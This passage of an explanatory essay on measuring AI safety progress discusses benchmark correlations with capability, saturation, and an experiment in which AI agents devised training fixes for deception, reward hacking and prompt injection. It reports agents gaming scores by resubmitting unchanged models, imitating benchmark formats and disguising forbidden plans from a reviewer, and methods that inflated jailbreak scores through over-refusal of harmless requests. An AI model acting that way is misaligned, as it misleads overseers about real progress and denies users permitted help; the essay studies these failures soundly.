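The trend we subtract depends on which models we use to estimate it. Ren and colleagues also studied 27 base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the bias benchmark, the capabilities correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. On HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, it was −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. One possible explanation is that chat models have learned to refuse some requests that an equally capable base model would answer.

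Adding more models of the same general kind can also change the result. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. The correlation between how often models recognised the safe records and their MMLU scores was 0.85 for the first nine models tested and 0.16 for all 20.

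The result also depended on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU for the same 20 models was 0.71. Someone could therefore use the same answers to argue either that R-Judge mostly measures ability or that it hardly measures it.

These differences could change how a new model is judged. In the earlier example, if a different set of older models showed 1.2 safety points for each point of ability, the expected gain would be 12 points, and the new model's gain of 11 would fall slightly short. Anyone who publishes an adjusted score should list the models used to calculate the trend and show how much the result changes when they leave some out.

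The correlations also depend on how widely the models vary in ability. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across such a wide range, ability is likely to outweigh many other differences. The correlations could be a good deal lower among the leading models of one year, which are much closer in ability.

### Saturated tests and changed tests

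Saturation can also hide progress. Wang and colleagues first measured resistance to jailbreaks with a single role-playing prompt. Of the 22 models, 11 refused every harmful request, so the test couldn't detect further improvement in those 11. When the researchers averaged results over three jailbreak prompts, no model had a perfect score.

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one gives scores room to rise again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose this year's best model scores 96 on the old test and 70 on the replacement, and next year's best model scores 78 on the replacement. A chart that joined 96 to 78 would show a fall of 18 points, although the new model scored 8 points higher than the old one on the only test they both took. Testers can avoid this by running several models on both tests and starting a new line on the chart.

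A new judge model can cause the same kind of break. If it is stricter than the last one, every model tested after the change will look worse. Testers who have kept the old answers can rescore them with the new judge. New test items are harder to handle because testers must run the old models on them, and developers may have withdrawn or altered the online versions by then.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that several of the most cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks. If testers correct a benchmark's answer key but don't rescore earlier models, part of any later rise or fall in scores will come from the correction.

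A test can come to measure something different even if nobody changes it. ANLI, a language test, consists of questions chosen because the leading models of the time got them wrong. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured a distinct kind of robustness, but by 2024 its capabilities correlation was 81.5%. They therefore recommend rechecking the correlation as training methods change.

Many safety properties have no usable record of scores. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly all leading developers report results on ability benchmarks, but few do so for benchmarks of responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness and privacy. The standardised data needed to track progress over time don't exist for fairness, privacy and explainability.

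### Automated researchers with a target

An experiment published in August 2026 tested more directly what happens when research aims to raise a safety score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and falling for prompt injection. The researchers chose these behaviours partly because benchmarks for them already existed.

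For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The agents tried to improve between three and five benchmark scores at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

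gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one of them. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 1% of the gaps on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of only 19%. The researchers also rejected any method that caused a clear fall in performance on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

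Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark for each behaviour and never told the agents about it. For prompt injection, the agents worked on three benchmarks of hidden or hostile instructions, and the held-back benchmark gave the model control of tools. The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which another model creates new situations and scores the worst resulting behaviour from 1 to 10. Finally, they applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

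For all ten behaviours, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The selected methods also did better in almost all the Petri audits, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The researchers compared the same model before and after training, so its ability is very unlikely to have risen enough to explain the results.

The methods made instruction-following worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the check for lost ability because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

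The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the humans made proposals. But each human had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Two of the paper's three authors have ties to Anthropic, whose models did the research, checked it for cheating and carried out the audits.

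Higher benchmark scores didn't always bring better audit results. For two behaviours, the researchers ranked the agents' methods by benchmark score and audited several of them. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
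| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audits came in the lower half of the ranking. Between the middle and the top, the agents kept raising their benchmark scores, but the audit results improved little or not at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have stopped providing useful guidance or the small models may have reached their limit, but they audited too few methods to be sure. Either way, a given increase in a safety score doesn't necessarily reflect the same improvement in safety at every point in the ranking.

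The experiment covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of safety research are hard for anyone to check. In those areas, automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving its users with unjustified confidence. Researchers can't use a held-back benchmark to catch these errors if nobody has been able to write one.

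### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The usual version of Goodhart's law, which Ren and colleagues quote, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks the team had not worked on, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the agents had made excellent progress against prompt injection.

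Chen and colleagues repeated the test with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark to improve. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's best method on three refusal benchmarks the team had not used to develop it, the average change in score was at most 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Methods could also raise their score on a single benchmark by making the model refuse harmless requests, so a separate check rejected methods that caused too many of these refusals. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One rejected method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, a team ranked by its HarmBench score would have had an incentive to choose such a method.

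According to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to manipulate it, and the more the work it measures will suffer. For example, teachers judged by exam results may spend their lessons on exam technique.

Campbell was writing about people, but Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their agents. They identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score through random variation. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and Chen and colleagues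 didn't select any of them as a final method.

The true number may be higher, because the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents and could have overlooked the same things they would. Cheating also wastes effort even when nobody is fooled, since an agent that resubmits an old model isn't looking for a better one.

Companies can misuse a safety score without breaking any rules. BBQ includes questions whose answers are clear from the passage, as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that the score on the clear questions had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, and criticized Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

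Targets can still be useful despite both laws. The agents asked to improve several varied benchmarks found methods that worked elsewhere, while those given only one mostly didn't. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because they couldn't tell in advance which would lead to general improvements. Evaluators also need to withhold some tests from the researchers, and replace those tests once the researchers start using the results to choose methods.

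The same problem affects the most ambitious part of the study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best training data had raised the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the audit score, so this result is weaker evidence of general safety than the results on the held-back tests.

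### Papers, staff and funding

Counts of papers, researchers and money measure effort rather than results. They can show that hardly anyone is working on a problem, which is useful to a funder, but an increase doesn't show that the work is succeeding. The three jailbreak teams proposed 1,188 methods between them, each with its own short paper, and the winners produced almost no improvement outside their own benchmarks.

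The counts also depend on what people call safety research. Ren and colleagues point out that people often automatically label the work of a company's safety team as safety research, and that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities research as safety research when they apply for grants. The number of safety papers could therefore double because researchers had changed how they describe their work.

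Wider measures of effort have the same limits. Stanford HAI reports that AI governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025, and that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. Over the same year, incidents in one public database rose from 233 to 362. Incident counts also depend on usage and reporting, so the rise doesn't show that the new staff achieved nothing.

Automation will make it harder to compare effort across years. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those prices, a fixed budget buys more than 37 times as many hours of agent work as human work, so the number of papers could rise steeply with no increase in funding or staff.
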